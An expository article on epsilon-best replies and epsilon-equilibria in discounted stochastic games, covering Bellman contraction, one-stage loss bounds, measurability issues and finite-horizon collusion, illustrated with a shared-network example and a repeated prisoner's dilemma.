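# Epsilon-Best Replies and Epsilon-Equilibria in Discounted Dynamic Games

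## Discounted games and the policies played in them

A discounted dynamic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. Most of the literature calls it a stochastic game or a Markov game. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two players with directly opposed interests, and Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, extended it to any number of players with any mix of interests. Fink's motivating case was a market in which several firms each make a decision every period. Their decisions affect the current period's outcome and, together with chance, the situation they face in the next. Each firm has to weigh what it gains now against its later position, and that balance depends on what its rivals do.

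Each player wants to keep its own long-run cost low, but that cost also depends on how the others play, so a player's policy (a rule for acting) is usually judged against the others' policies. A best reply is a policy that achieves the lowest possible cost given the others' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best reply to the rest. Epsilon-best replies and epsilon-equilibria relax these definitions by letting each player's cost exceed the minimum by up to a small amount, epsilon.

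### The model and its costs

A finite discounted game, in the form that Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, use, has these ingredients:

- players 1, …, N;
- a finite set of states, with x for a typical state;
- a finite set of actions for each player, with a = (a_1, …, a_N) for a joint action;
- a stage cost c_i(x, a) for each player i, which depends on the state and on everybody's action;
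- transition probabilities P(x' | x, a), the chance that x' is the next state after joint action a in state x;
- a discount factor β (beta), from 0 up to but not including 1.

At stage t all players see the state x_t and choose actions simultaneously. Each player then incurs its stage cost, and the next state x_(t+1) is drawn according to the transition probabilities. Arslan and Yüksel let each player have its own discount factor. Using a common β here simplifies the notation and changes nothing of substance. A game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty. If there is only one state, the model is a repeated game, in which the players play the same one-stage game forever.

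Write π for a joint policy, one policy per player. Player i's discounted cost from starting state x is

J_i(π, x) = E[ Σ β^t c_i(x_t, a_t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … with x_0 = x.

The expectation E averages over the random transitions and any randomness in the players' choices. The sum is always finite because, if no stage cost exceeds K in absolute value, the costs from stage T onwards contribute at most β^T K/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, a cost ten stages ahead is weighted at about 35% of its undiscounted value, and a cost fifty stages ahead at about 0.5%. We can also interpret β as the probability that play continues after each stage, in which case the expected total of the undiscounted costs until play stops equals the discounted sum.

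Many papers, such as *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021), have players maximise payoffs instead of minimising costs. The two conventions differ only in sign. As Fink wrote, "Negative cost is thus a gain." *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) makes the same point about the one-player case, where every result carries over once minima become maxima.

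A difference in scale matters more. Some authors multiply the discounted sum by (1 − β) to get the normalised cost. Since the weights (1 − β)β^t add up to one, this is a weighted average of stage costs and is on the same scale as a single stage cost. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) takes all stage payoffs between 0 and 1, and normalisation then keeps total payoffs in that range. Without normalisation, one unit at every stage for ever adds up to 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. An error of 0.5 in discounted cost at β = 0.9 is therefore only 0.05 in normalised cost. Anyone who compares values of epsilon across papers has to check which scale each one uses.

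### A shared network

In a small example, two users share a network that is either clear or congested. At each stage, each user chooses light or heavy use. A user loses 4 whenever the network is congested, and a further 1 for choosing light use, which means forgoing something the user wanted. The network is congested at the next stage with probability 0 if neither user chose heavy use, 1/2 if one did, and 1 if both did, regardless of its current state. The discount factor is 0.9.

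Suppose both users always use the network lightly. From a clear start the network stays clear, and each user's cost is 1 at every stage, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From a congested start each user's cost is 4 + 1 = 5 at the first stage, and the network is clear from then on, so the total is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The normalised costs are 1 and 1.4. If both users always use the network heavily, it is congested at every stage after the first, and each user's total cost is 36 from a clear start and 40 from a congested one.

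### Kinds of policy

A policy maps what a player has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The most general kind is a *history-dependent* policy, which may use the whole history of play. For example, a network user might use the network lightly until the other user first uses it heavily, then use it heavily forever.

Models differ in what the history includes. In the traditional model, set out in Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools*, every player learns the full joint action after each stage. In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) assume that a player sees the states, its own actions and its own costs, but never the others' actions. This restriction makes the grudge-holding policy harder to carry out in the shared network. A user who was light and then finds the network congested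 can infer that the other was heavy. If the network is clear, the user cannot tell whether the other was heavy, because one heavy user leaves it clear half the time.

A *Markov* policy depends only on the current state and the date, such as "heavy at even-numbered stages, light at odd ones". A *stationary* policy ignores the date as well: "heavy when the network is clear, light when it is congested". The classes are nested, so that every stationary policy is also a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is a special case of a history-dependent one. (Usage is not uniform. The common term "Markov perfect equilibrium" often refers to stationary policies.)

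A policy can also be deterministic or randomised. A *deterministic* policy names one action for each situation, such as "always light". A *randomised* policy gives probabilities, as in "heavy with probability 1/3 when the network is clear, light when it is congested". A network user has four stationary deterministic policies, since there are two actions for each of two states. Its stationary randomised policies form a square, with one coordinate for the probability of heavy use in each state. A Markov policy needs such a pair of numbers for every date, and a history-dependent policy needs a number for every finite history, so the spaces of these policies are infinite-dimensional.

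A player could also randomise just once, by drawing a complete deterministic policy at the start and sticking to it. Sorin points out that this adds nothing to randomising afresh at each stage. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn, the two methods can produce the same probabilities over courses of play if players remember what they knew and did.

Much of the literature accepts the restriction to stationary policies, although it looks drastic, for two reasons. First, as *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) argues, under discounting the continuations from a given state offer players the same payoffs whatever the date. The second and stronger reason is a theorem about a single player.

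### One player against stationary opponents

Suppose every player except i has settled on a stationary policy, and write π_−i for their policies together. When player i takes action b in state x, the others' actions are random, but their probabilities depend on x alone. Player i can average over them and obtain two fixed tables:

C(x, b) = expected stage cost of b in state x against π_−i;

M(x' | x, b) = probability that x' follows when i takes b in state x against π_−i.

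These are the ingredients of a Markov decision process. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, states the general result that a player facing a fixed profile of stationary policies has a one-person decision problem, with the opponents treated as part of the environment. The reduction to these states depends on the opponents' policies being stationary. If an opponent's behaviour depended on the date or on past actions, the averages for a given state could change over time, and the state alone would no longer describe what player i faces.

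Let v*(x) be the lowest cost player i can reach from x. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v*(x) = min over b of [ C(x, b) + β Σ M(x' | x, b) v*(x') ], summed over next states x'.

In words, the lowest total cost is the smallest achievable sum of today's cost and the discounted lowest cost from tomorrow's state. Since v* appears on both sides, we must show that the equation has exactly one solution. Let T be the operator that takes any list of numbers v, one per state, and returns the right-hand side with v in place of v*. Let d be the largest gap between two lists v and w in any state. Replacing v with w changes the bracket by at most βd, because the future enters as β times an average, and an average of gaps no larger than d is no larger than d. The minimum over b changes by no more than the largest change in the brackets, so Tv and Tw differ by at most βd in every state.

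An operator that shrinks every gap by a fixed factor below one is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and the lists produced by applying it repeatedly from any starting list converge to it. Fink proved the contraction property for all players' costs at once, with their policies held fixed.

In the shared network, suppose the other user is always light and the starting list is (0, 0) for the clear and congested states. Successive applications of T give (0, 4), (1, 5) and (1.9, 5.9), and the lists approach (10, 14). The distance to this limit is 10 after the first application, and each later application reduces it by a tenth, to 9 and then 8.1. Heavy use minimises cost in the first application, because the starting list sets future costs to zero, and light use does so in every later one.

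No policy, even a history-dependent one, has an expected cost below the fixed point v*. The following proof adapts Grand-Clément's from rewards to costs. Suppose a player follows any policy and has reached state x after any history. One more stage under that policy, followed by a continuation cost of v*, has an expected cost of at least v*(x), because v*(x) is the minimum of that quantity over actions and no random mixture of actions can average less than the minimum. Repeating the argument over T stages shows that their expected cost, plus β^T times the expected v* of the state reached, is still at least v*(x). The last term vanishes as T grows, so the policy's full cost is at least v*(x). A player attains this bound with a stationary, deterministic policy that takes a minimising action in every state. A player facing stationary opponents therefore gains nothing from using memory, tracking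 the date or randomising.

It helps to record the value of each action separately. The optimal action value Q*(x, b) is player i's expected discounted cost if it takes b in state x now and acts optimally afterwards, while the others keep to π_−i:

Q*(x, b) = C(x, b) + β Σ M(x' | x, b) min over b' of Q*(x', b').

The smallest entry of Q* in state x is v*(x). The whole table belongs to one particular π_−i, and in general it shifts when an opponent changes policy. For a network user whose opponent is always light, it is:

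| State | Action | Cost now | Chance of congestion next | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | light | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| clear | heavy | 0 | 1/2 | 10.8 |
| congested | light | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| congested | heavy | 4 | 1/2 | 14.8 |

### Exact best replies and exact equilibria

Player i's policy is an *exact best reply* to π_−i if no other policy gives player i a lower cost from any starting state. Against stationary opponents, the stationary best replies are the policies that, in each state, put probability only on actions with the smallest Q*.

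A best reply must be optimal from every starting state, so a policy that is optimal from only one may not qualify. Suppose one network user is always light, and the other is light when the network is clear but heavy when it is congested. From a clear start congestion never occurs, so the second user's cost is 10, the same as if it were always light. But its policy is not a best reply, because from a congested start its cost is about 15.45 when it could have been 14. Grand-Clément calls optimality from every state uniform optimality, and compares it to subgame perfection, the requirement that players act optimally even in parts of the game that play never reaches.

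A joint policy is an *exact equilibrium* if every player's policy is an exact best reply to the others'. In the shared network, always-light is an exact equilibrium. Against an opponent who is always light, a user who switches to heavy use for one stage saves 1 immediately. The switch also raises the chance of congestion at the next stage from 0 to 1/2. Congestion costs 4, so the switch adds 0.9 × 1/2 × 4 = 1.8 in expected discounted cost. The net loss is 0.8 in either state, which is the gap between the light and heavy rows of the table. Light use is therefore the best choice in both states, and since the users are in identical positions, neither can gain by switching to any other policy.

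The conclusion depends on how patient the users are. Switching to heavy use saves a user 1 today and adds a discounted cost of 2β tomorrow, so always-light is an equilibrium only when β is at least 1/2. When β is below 1/2, tomorrow's congestion matters too little to either user, and always-heavy is the equilibrium.

Every finite discounted game has at least one exact equilibrium in stationary policies, possibly randomised, as Fink and, independently, Takahashi proved in 1964.

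## What an epsilon-best reply is

A policy is not an exact best reply if its cost exceeds the minimum from even one starting state, even by a thousandth. An epsilon-best reply allows a margin for error, and the definition must specify which starting states that margin applies to.

Take a number ε ≥ 0, the opponents' policies π_−i, and a policy class Π_i for player i. In the definition that Yongacoglu and colleagues use, a policy π_i in Π_i is an *epsilon-best reply* to π_−i over Π_i if

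J_i(π_i, π_−i, x) ≤ inf J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + ε for every state x,

with the infimum over all policies π'_i in Π_i. The infimum is the largest number that no policy's cost falls below. It equals the minimum if some policy attains it, and with bounded costs it exists even if none does. The *loss* of π_i from x is its cost from x minus this infimum. An epsilon-best reply is therefore a policy whose loss is at most ε from every starting state.

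The same ε applies in every state, but the policy that the reply is compared with may differ between states, since each x has its own infimum. In a finite game with stationary opponents, one policy is optimal from every state, so this makes no difference. The choice of Π_i can matter much more, because leaving out good policies makes the condition easier to meet. Below, Π_i contains all of player i's policies, including history-dependent ones.

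Against stationary opponents in a finite game, the infimum from x is the smallest entry of Q* in that state. The condition becomes

J_i(π_i, π_−i, x) ≤ min over b of Q*(x, b) + ε for every state x.

To check a stationary policy, one computes Q*, finds the policy's own costs by solving one linear equation per state, and compares the two.

In the shared network with β = 0.9 and an opponent who is always light, take again the policy "light when clear, heavy when congested". Its loss is 0 from a clear start. From a congested start its cost of 15.45, against a minimum of 14, makes the loss 1.45. The policy is an epsilon-best reply for ε = 1.5 but not for ε = 1. The same calculation for all four stationary deterministic policies gives these losses:

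| Policy | Loss from clear | Loss from congested | Average loss if 10% of starts are congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| always light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| light when clear, heavy when congested | 0 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| heavy when clear, light when congested | 5.52 | 4.97 | 5.46 |
| always heavy | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An epsilon-best reply can differ considerably from the exact one. With ε = 0.5, a user who always chooses light use when the network is clear may choose heavy use up to 49% of the time when it is congested. A user who always chooses light use when the network is congested may choose heavy use only about 6% of the time when it is clear. The limit is lower for the second user because that user's network is usually clear, so the mistake keeps recurring.

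### Every state, one state or an average

Some authors require the loss to be small only from one fixed starting state, or only on average when the starting state is drawn from a distribution μ. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, define approximate equilibria both with this weaker requirement and with a bound that must hold at every state, and they call the second kind "perfect".

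The choice changes which policies qualify. With ε = 0.2, "light when clear, heavy when congested" qualifies if play starts from clear, or if the bound applies on average and 10% of starts are congested. It does not qualify if the bound must hold from every state.

A bound on the average loss still limits the loss from each state x with μ(x) > 0. Because losses are never negative, an average loss of at most ε means a loss of at most ε/μ(x) from x. The loss in the table equals this limit, since 0.145/0.1 = 1.45. If μ(x) = 0, the average puts no limit on the loss from x.

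Similarly, if a stationary policy has a loss of at most ε from a single starting state x, and play reaches state y at stage t with probability q, then the loss from y is at most ε/(β^t q). This bound is loose if play reaches y rarely or late. The weaker versions therefore suit a problem that restarts from a known distribution, such as a simulation. The every-state version is safer if the start is unknown or an accident might push play into an unusual state.

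Even that version barely restricts late play when a policy is not stationary. Suppose a network user is light for the first fifty stages and heavy from then on, against an opponent who is always light. The loss counted from stage 50 is 8, but discounted to the start it is only 8 × 0.9^50, or about 0.04. The policy is therefore an epsilon-best reply for ε = 0.05, although it eventually becomes as bad as a policy can be in this example. A stationary policy cannot deteriorate like this, because any state it reaches could also have been the starting state.

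### From one stage to the whole game

It is often easier to check a player's choices one stage at a time than to compare complete policies. Let J(x) be the cost of a stationary policy π_i against stationary opponents, and define its *one-stage loss* in state x as

e(x) = J(x) − min over b of [ C(x, b) + β Σ M(x' | x, b) J(x') ].

This is the amount the player would save by choosing the best action now and then returning to π_i.

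If the total loss is at most ε from every state, every one-stage loss is also at most ε. Changing one action and then returning to the old policy is itself a policy, so it cannot improve on the old policy by more than the best policy does.

The converse is weaker. Suppose every one-stage loss is at most δ, and let D be the largest total loss from any state. By the definition of e(x),

J(x) ≤ δ + min over b of [ C(x, b) + β Σ M(x' | x, b) J(x') ].

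The costs J exceed the optimal costs v* by at most D. Replacing J with v* on the right therefore lowers the minimum by at most βD, and what remains is v*(x), by the Bellman equation. Hence J(x) ≤ δ + βD + v*(x) in every state. It follows that D ≤ δ + βD, or

D ≤ δ/(1 − β).

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gives both directions for games with a continuum of states. To guarantee a total loss of at most ε, each one-stage loss must be at most ε(1 − β), which is ε/10 at β = 0.9 and ε/100 at β = 0.99.

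This factor cannot be made smaller in general. Suppose a network user chooses heavy use with probability p at every stage, in both states, against an opponent who is always light. Each heavy choice loses 0.8, so the one-stage loss is 0.8p. This loss recurs at every stage, so the total is 0.8p × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8p, exactly ten times the one-stage loss. With p = 0.05, the user loses 0.04 per stage and 0.4 overall.

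For other policies the bound is much larger than the actual loss. The policy "light when clear, heavy when congested" has a one-stage loss of 1.45 in the congested state and 0 in the clear one. The bound on its total loss is 14.5, but the actual total is the same as the one-stage loss, 1.45, because one light choice moves the network to the clear state, where the policy has no loss.

A different one-stage test compares actions by their Q* values, which assume that the player acts optimally afterwards. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, use it for players who estimate Q* from experience. A deterministic policy passes if its action in each state has a Q* value within a tolerance of the smallest. With a tolerance of zero, exactly the deterministic stationary best replies pass. With a positive tolerance δ, a policy that passes can again lose up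 to δ/(1 − β) in total. In the network, "always heavy" passes at a tolerance of 0.8 and loses 8. The paper avoids such losses by setting the tolerance below the smallest nonzero difference between two actions' Q* values, so that only optimal actions pass when the estimates are accurate.

The factor 1/(1 − β) also appears when a player replaces a complicated policy with a simple one. Furukawa (1968), in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws*, proves a result that covers the ordinary one-player problem as a special case: if some policy has a loss of at most ε from every state, some stationary policy has a loss of at most ε/(1 − β). If the original policy is deterministic, its first action in each state must be within ε of the best by the Q* test, since otherwise the total loss would exceed ε even with optimal play afterwards. Repeating that first action whenever the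 state recurs can then lose at most ε at each stage. For example, a network user who is heavy once and light ever after loses 0.8, while one who is heavy forever loses 8.

### How large epsilon is

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the cost scale and the discount factor. For example, if costs change from dollars to cents, an ε of 0.5 has to become 50 to admit the same policies.

The discount factor has a larger effect. Against an opponent who is always light, a network user's total loss is the loss from one heavy choice multiplied by the expected discounted number of heavy choices. At β = 0.9 the loss from one heavy choice is 0.8 and the total is at most 8, so every policy is an epsilon-best reply for ε = 8. At β = 0.99 the loss from one heavy choice is 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98, and a user who is always heavy loses 98. A user who chooses heavy use with a constant probability p loses 98p,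 so ε = 8 limits p to about 0.08.

Normalised costs remove most of this difference, so they are better for comparing games with different discount factors. If the normalised loss may be at most 0.1, the constant probability of heavy use can be at most 0.125 at β = 0.9 and 0.102 at β = 0.99. Daskalakis and colleagues normalise, with stage rewards between −1 and 1. Levy does not normalise the discounted sum, and neither do Yongacoglu and colleagues.

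With normalisation, one-stage losses of at most δ guarantee a total loss of at most δ, but a normalised loss of ε allows a one-stage loss of ε/(1 − β). A user who is heavy at the first stage and light afterwards has a normalised loss of 0.08 at β = 0.9, but only 0.0098 at β = 0.99. As β approaches 1, the normalised loss from any mistake that lasts a fixed number of stages falls below any fixed ε. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the player cares about the long-run average or about the losses at those particular stages.

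### When no policy attains the lowest cost

In a finite game, a player facing stationary opponents always has an exact best reply, so accepting a positive ε is a matter of convenience. With infinitely many actions, an exact best reply may not exist, and a positive ε is then necessary. Suppose a network user chooses what share p of its traffic to send heavily, where 0 < p ≤ 1, and both its stage cost and the chance of congestion change in proportion to p. Against an opponent who is always light, a constant share p costs 10 + 8p from a clear start. The infimum is 10, but every permitted share raises the cost above that, so no policy attains it and there is no exact best reply. For any positive ε up to 8, however, the constant share p = ε/8 is an epsilon-best reply.

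The same idea works generally if costs are bounded and there are finitely or countably many states. Sudderth, in *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, gives a construction for rewards, which carries over to costs as follows. In each state x, choose an action f(x) with

C(x, f(x)) + β Σ M(x' | x, f(x)) v*(x') ≤ v*(x) + ε(1 − β).

Such an action exists because v*(x) is the infimum of the left side over all actions. Now suppose the player uses f for n stages and then pays a final cost of v* in whatever state it has reached. For n = 1 the expected cost is at most v*(x) + ε(1 − β). Each extra stage adds at most another ε(1 − β), discounted to the start, so for n stages the excess over v*(x) is at most

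ε(1 − β)(1 + β + … + β^(n−1)) < ε.

As n grows, the final cost approaches zero and the total approaches the cost of using f forever, so the stationary policy f is an epsilon-best reply. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, shows that the bound on costs can be replaced with weaker conditions when states and actions are countable. The main one is a bound on the expected reward at the next stage minus the current reward.

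The proof does depend on discounting. At β = 1 the allowance ε(1 − β) is zero, and the conclusion can fail. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, describes an undiscounted example by the mathematician David Blackwell. At position n, a player can leave with 2^n − 1 dollars, or gamble on an even chance of moving to position n + 1 or losing everything. Planning to leave k positions later is worth 2^n − 2^(−k) dollars, so the player can get as close as they like to 2^n but cannot reach it. A stationary policy that never leaves earns nothing, and one that leaves at some position earns a dollar less than 2^n there. So no stationary policy comes within half a dollar of the best from every position. But Blackwell also proved that if the best average over a starting distribution is finite, then for any positive ε some stationary policy comes within ε of it. In this example, such a policy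 leaves only at positions where play is unlikely to start.

With uncountably many states, choosing a nearly optimal action separately in each state may not produce a Borel measurable policy, even under discounting. This matters because expected costs are defined only if policies are measurable, meaning roughly that probabilities can be assigned to the sets of states in which they choose given actions. The standard requirement uses Borel sets, the sets formed from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

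Blackwell settled what remains true in 1965, for bounded rewards and Borel sets of states and actions. Furukawa restates the three results:

- For every starting distribution p and every ε > 0, there is a stationary policy that is (p, ε)-optimal. Compared with any other policy, it is worse by at most ε except on a set of starting states that has probability zero under p.
- If there are countably many actions, there is a stationary policy whose loss is at most ε from every state.
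- If there are finitely many actions, there is an exactly optimal stationary policy.

The exceptions in the general case can be unavoidable. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, describes the kind of set that causes them. Suppose states and actions are both numbers from 0 to 1. There is a Borel set B of state-action pairs such that E, the set of states x for which (x, b) is in B for some action b, is not Borel. Suppose also that the player's cost is 0 if the initial state and first action form a pair in B and 1 otherwise, with no later costs. The lowest cost is then 0 on E and 1 elsewhere, so it is not Borel measurable as a function of the initial state.

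If a deterministic Borel policy f had a loss of at most ε from every state, for some ε below 1, its cost would be 0 at every state in E, so E would be the set of states x for which (x, f(x)) lies in B. That set is Borel because f is Borel, but E is not Borel, so no such policy exists. The same is true of randomised policies.

One remedy is to allow universally measurable policies as well as Borel ones. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution on the Borel sets, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. Expected costs are still well defined for these policies. Sudderth credits work by Blackwell, Ralph Strauch, David Freedman, Dimitri Bertsekas, Steven Shreve and others with showing that good policies of this kind always exist in Blackwell's setting. Another remedy is to assume more about the problem. Borel policies are enough for any positive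 ε under Light's conditions, which include compact action sets, transitions that vary continuously, and rewards that cannot jump downwards at a limit point.

Neither remedy is needed when each player has finitely many actions, as in the games in Levy's paper. Each player there has an exact stationary best reply to any Borel measurable stationary policies of the others, even though the states form a continuum.

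## What an epsilon-equilibrium is and what it leaves open

An epsilon-equilibrium applies the test for an epsilon-best reply to every player at once. A joint policy π is an *epsilon-equilibrium* if, for every player i and every state x,

J_i(π, x) ≤ inf J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + ε,

with the infimum over all of player i's policies π'_i, including history-dependent ones. Setting ε = 0 gives an exact equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues define the concept this way for finite games, and Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *Existence of ε-Nash Equilibria in Nonzero-Sum Borel Stochastic Games*, use the same condition when states and actions form a continuum.

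The definition limits how much each player could lower its cost by changing its own policy, but not how much the other players' mistakes add to that cost. Suppose both users of the shared network choose heavy use with probability 0.05 at every stage, with β = 0.9. Each user could lower its cost by at most 0.4 by changing its own policy, the same as against an opponent who is always light, so the joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.4. But each heavy choice also adds 1.8 to the other user's cost, which raises each user's cost by a further 0.9 over the whole game. From a clear start, each user's cost is 11.3, compared with 10 if both are always light. The difference of 1.3 is more than three times ε.

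### Distance from exact equilibria

The gap can be far wider. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma with β = 0.9, in which each player's stage cost is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | 2.01 |
| Player defects | 0.99 | 2 |

If both players always cooperate, each incurs a cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best reply to an opponent who always cooperates is to defect at every stage, which lowers the cost to 9.9. Always cooperating is therefore a 0.1-equilibrium. It is not an exact equilibrium, because defecting saves 0.01 at every stage whatever the other player does. A stationary opponent never reacts, so the only best reply is to defect forever. The only exact equilibrium in stationary policies is therefore for both players to defect forever, at a cost of 20 each. This is twice the cost of the 0.1-equilibrium, and each player's action differs between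 the two equilibria at every stage.

Every stationary joint policy in this game is a 0.1-equilibrium. A player who cooperates with probability c at each stage loses 0.01c per stage, or 0.1c in total. If both players use the same c, each has a total cost of 20 − 10c, which differs from the cost at the exact equilibrium by 100 times the loss. We can make this ratio as large as we like by replacing 0.01 with a small enough number.

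Policies with memory allow an exact equilibrium in which both players always cooperate, at a cost of 10 each. Each player cooperates until somebody defects and defects forever after that. A player who defects first saves 0.01 at once, but then incurs a cost of 2 instead of 1 at every later stage, which adds 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Carrying out the punishment is also optimal, since defecting is the best reply to an opponent who will defect forever. The players do not need to see each other's actions, because they can infer them from their own costs. The 0.1-equilibrium in stationary policies thus has the same costs as an exact equilibrium, but that exact equilibrium is not stationary. With β = 0, threats about the future have no effect. Cooperation at the first stage is then a 0.01-equilibrium with a cost of 1 each, while every exact equilibrium has a cost of 2 each.

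A small epsilon can admit such distant policies because a small change in the game can turn them into exact equilibria. If the cost of mutual cooperation falls by 0.005 and a lone defector's cost rises by 0.005, both equal 0.995, and always cooperating becomes an exact equilibrium. This changes total costs by at most 0.05, or ε/2. In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) prove more generally that every exact equilibrium of a game whose total payoffs are within ε/2 of the original's is an epsilon-equilibrium of the original, and that every epsilon-equilibrium in deterministic policies is an exact equilibrium of some such game. An analyst who knows payoffs only to within ε/2 can therefore find every equilibrium the true game might have by listing the model's epsilon-equilibria, whereas the model's exact equilibria can miss some. For example,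 if a single player chooses between options worth 0 and −ε in the model, the second is never optimal there, but it is optimal if the true values are equal.

The converse fails for randomised policies, because a player may choose a bad action with a small probability. For example, the network users who are heavy with probability 0.05 have a loss of 0.4, but a single heavy choice loses 0.8. Shifting total costs by at most 0.2 cannot close a gap of 0.8, so in any game that close to the original, a user would do better never to choose heavy.

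### Epsilon going to zero

Conversely, in a finite game, stationary policies close enough to an exact equilibrium form an epsilon-equilibrium. Let L(π) be the largest of any player's losses from any state under the stationary joint policy π. Then π is an epsilon-equilibrium exactly when L(π) ≤ ε, and an exact equilibrium exactly when L(π) = 0.

The function L is continuous. For a fixed π, player i's costs solve a system of linear equations, one per state. The coefficients vary continuously with the probabilities in π, and the solution is always unique because β < 1, so the costs vary continuously too. The lowest cost that player i can reach against π_−i is the minimum of finitely many such costs, one for each of its stationary deterministic policies, so it is also continuous. Each loss is the difference of these two continuous functions. L therefore stays below ε in some region around any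 exact stationary equilibrium.

We can also estimate the size of this region. Let stage costs lie between 0 and 1, let π* be an exact stationary equilibrium, and let π be a stationary joint policy so close to it that we can draw the two joint actions together in each state and have them differ with probability at most d. Play under the two policies then coincides until the first difference. That difference occurs at stage t with probability at most d, and it changes a player's cost by at most β^t/(1 − β). Summing over t, each player's cost changes by at most d/(1 − β)². The same estimate applies to any fixed policy that player i might use while the others move from π*_−i to π_−i, so its lowest attainable cost changes by no more than this either. Hence

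L(π) ≤ 2d/(1 − β)².

If β = 0.9, then d = 0.0005 is enough to guarantee a 0.1-equilibrium. The bound is often much larger than the actual loss. For network users who are heavy with probability p and have stage costs from 0 to 5, the bound is 2000p, while the actual loss is 8p.

Let π_n be a sequence of stationary joint policies with L(π_n) ≤ ε_n, where ε_n goes to 0. If the sequence or any subsequence converges to some π, continuity gives L(π) = 0, so π is an exact equilibrium. A convergent subsequence always exists because the stationary joint policies of a finite game are finite lists of probabilities that form a closed, bounded set, and such a set is compact.

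It follows that for every distance r > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that every stationary epsilon-equilibrium lies within r of an exact one. Otherwise there would be a sequence of stationary epsilon-equilibria, with ε tending to 0, that all stayed at least r away from every exact equilibrium. A subsequence would converge to an exact equilibrium, so its terms would eventually lie within r of that equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

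This result is of limited practical use because its proof gives no value for ε. In the prisoner's dilemma above, ε has to be below 0.01 to keep each player's probability of cooperating below 0.1, even though total costs are between 10 and 20. Someone who computes a stationary 0.01-equilibrium of an unfamiliar game knows that no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, but not how far away the nearest exact equilibrium is. The compactness argument also requires finitely many states and actions, so it does not always apply when there is a continuum of states.

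### Play after a finite horizon

Policies that depend on the date or on history have another kind of freedom. Suppose stage costs lie between 0 and 1, and let J_i^T be player i's discounted cost over the first T stages only. Take a joint policy that is an exact equilibrium for these T-stage costs from every starting state, and extend it beyond stage T in any way at all. Call the result π. For any alternative policy π'_i,

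J_i(π, x) ≤ J_i^T(π, x) + β^T/(1 − β)
≤ J_i^T(π'_i, π_−i, x) + β^T/(1 − β)
≤ J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + β^T/(1 − β).

The first line holds because the stages from T onwards cost at most β^T/(1 − β), the second because π is an equilibrium over the first T stages, and the third because stage costs are never negative. So π is an epsilon-equilibrium of the infinite game as soon as

β^T/(1 − β) ≤ ε.

For β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this requires 0.9^T ≤ 0.01, and the smallest such T is 44. The players may do anything from stage 44 on. For β = 0.99 and the same ε, T is 688. If ε = 0.1 refers to normalised costs instead, the condition is β^T ≤ 0.1, and T is 22 for β = 0.9 and 230 for β = 0.99.

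The first T stages can be solved backwards. At the last counted stage, the players face a separate one-stage game in each state, and a finite one-stage game always has an equilibrium. The equilibrium costs, discounted by β, become the future costs in the games one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. In the shared network with β = 0.9, this gives light use at every stage except the last counted one, where both users choose heavy because the congestion that follows isn't counted. With stage costs of up to 5, a horizon of 59 stages is enough for ε = 0.1. The resulting joint policy is Markov if its extension past the first T stages ignores history. This proves that approximate equilibria exist without finding a stationary one.

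### Collusion in a market that ends

The best-known use of this freedom is in games with a known last stage. In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, the exact equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Both players defect in the last stage because nothing follows it. Since their play there is settled, they have no reason to cooperate in the stage before it either, and the same argument applies to every earlier stage. Applied to firms, it implies that a cartel with a known final date should never form.

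In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Radner (1980) asked what happens if firms are satisfied with getting close to their best replies. Firms in his model choose their outputs in each of finitely many periods, and total output determines the price. He showed that if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are epsilon-equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given length of time. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

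Mailath and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to show why the first result holds. Each player gets 2 per stage if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. The players cooperate until somebody defects, and defect from then on. For patient players, the best deviation is to defect only in the final stage, when no punishment can follow, which gains 1. Averaged over N stages, as in Radner's model, the gain is 1/N, so for any positive ε a long enough game has an epsilon-equilibrium with cooperation throughout. Discounting also shrinks the gain from a late defection. With β = 0.9 and 23 stages, the gain discounted to the start is 0.9^22, or just under 0.1.

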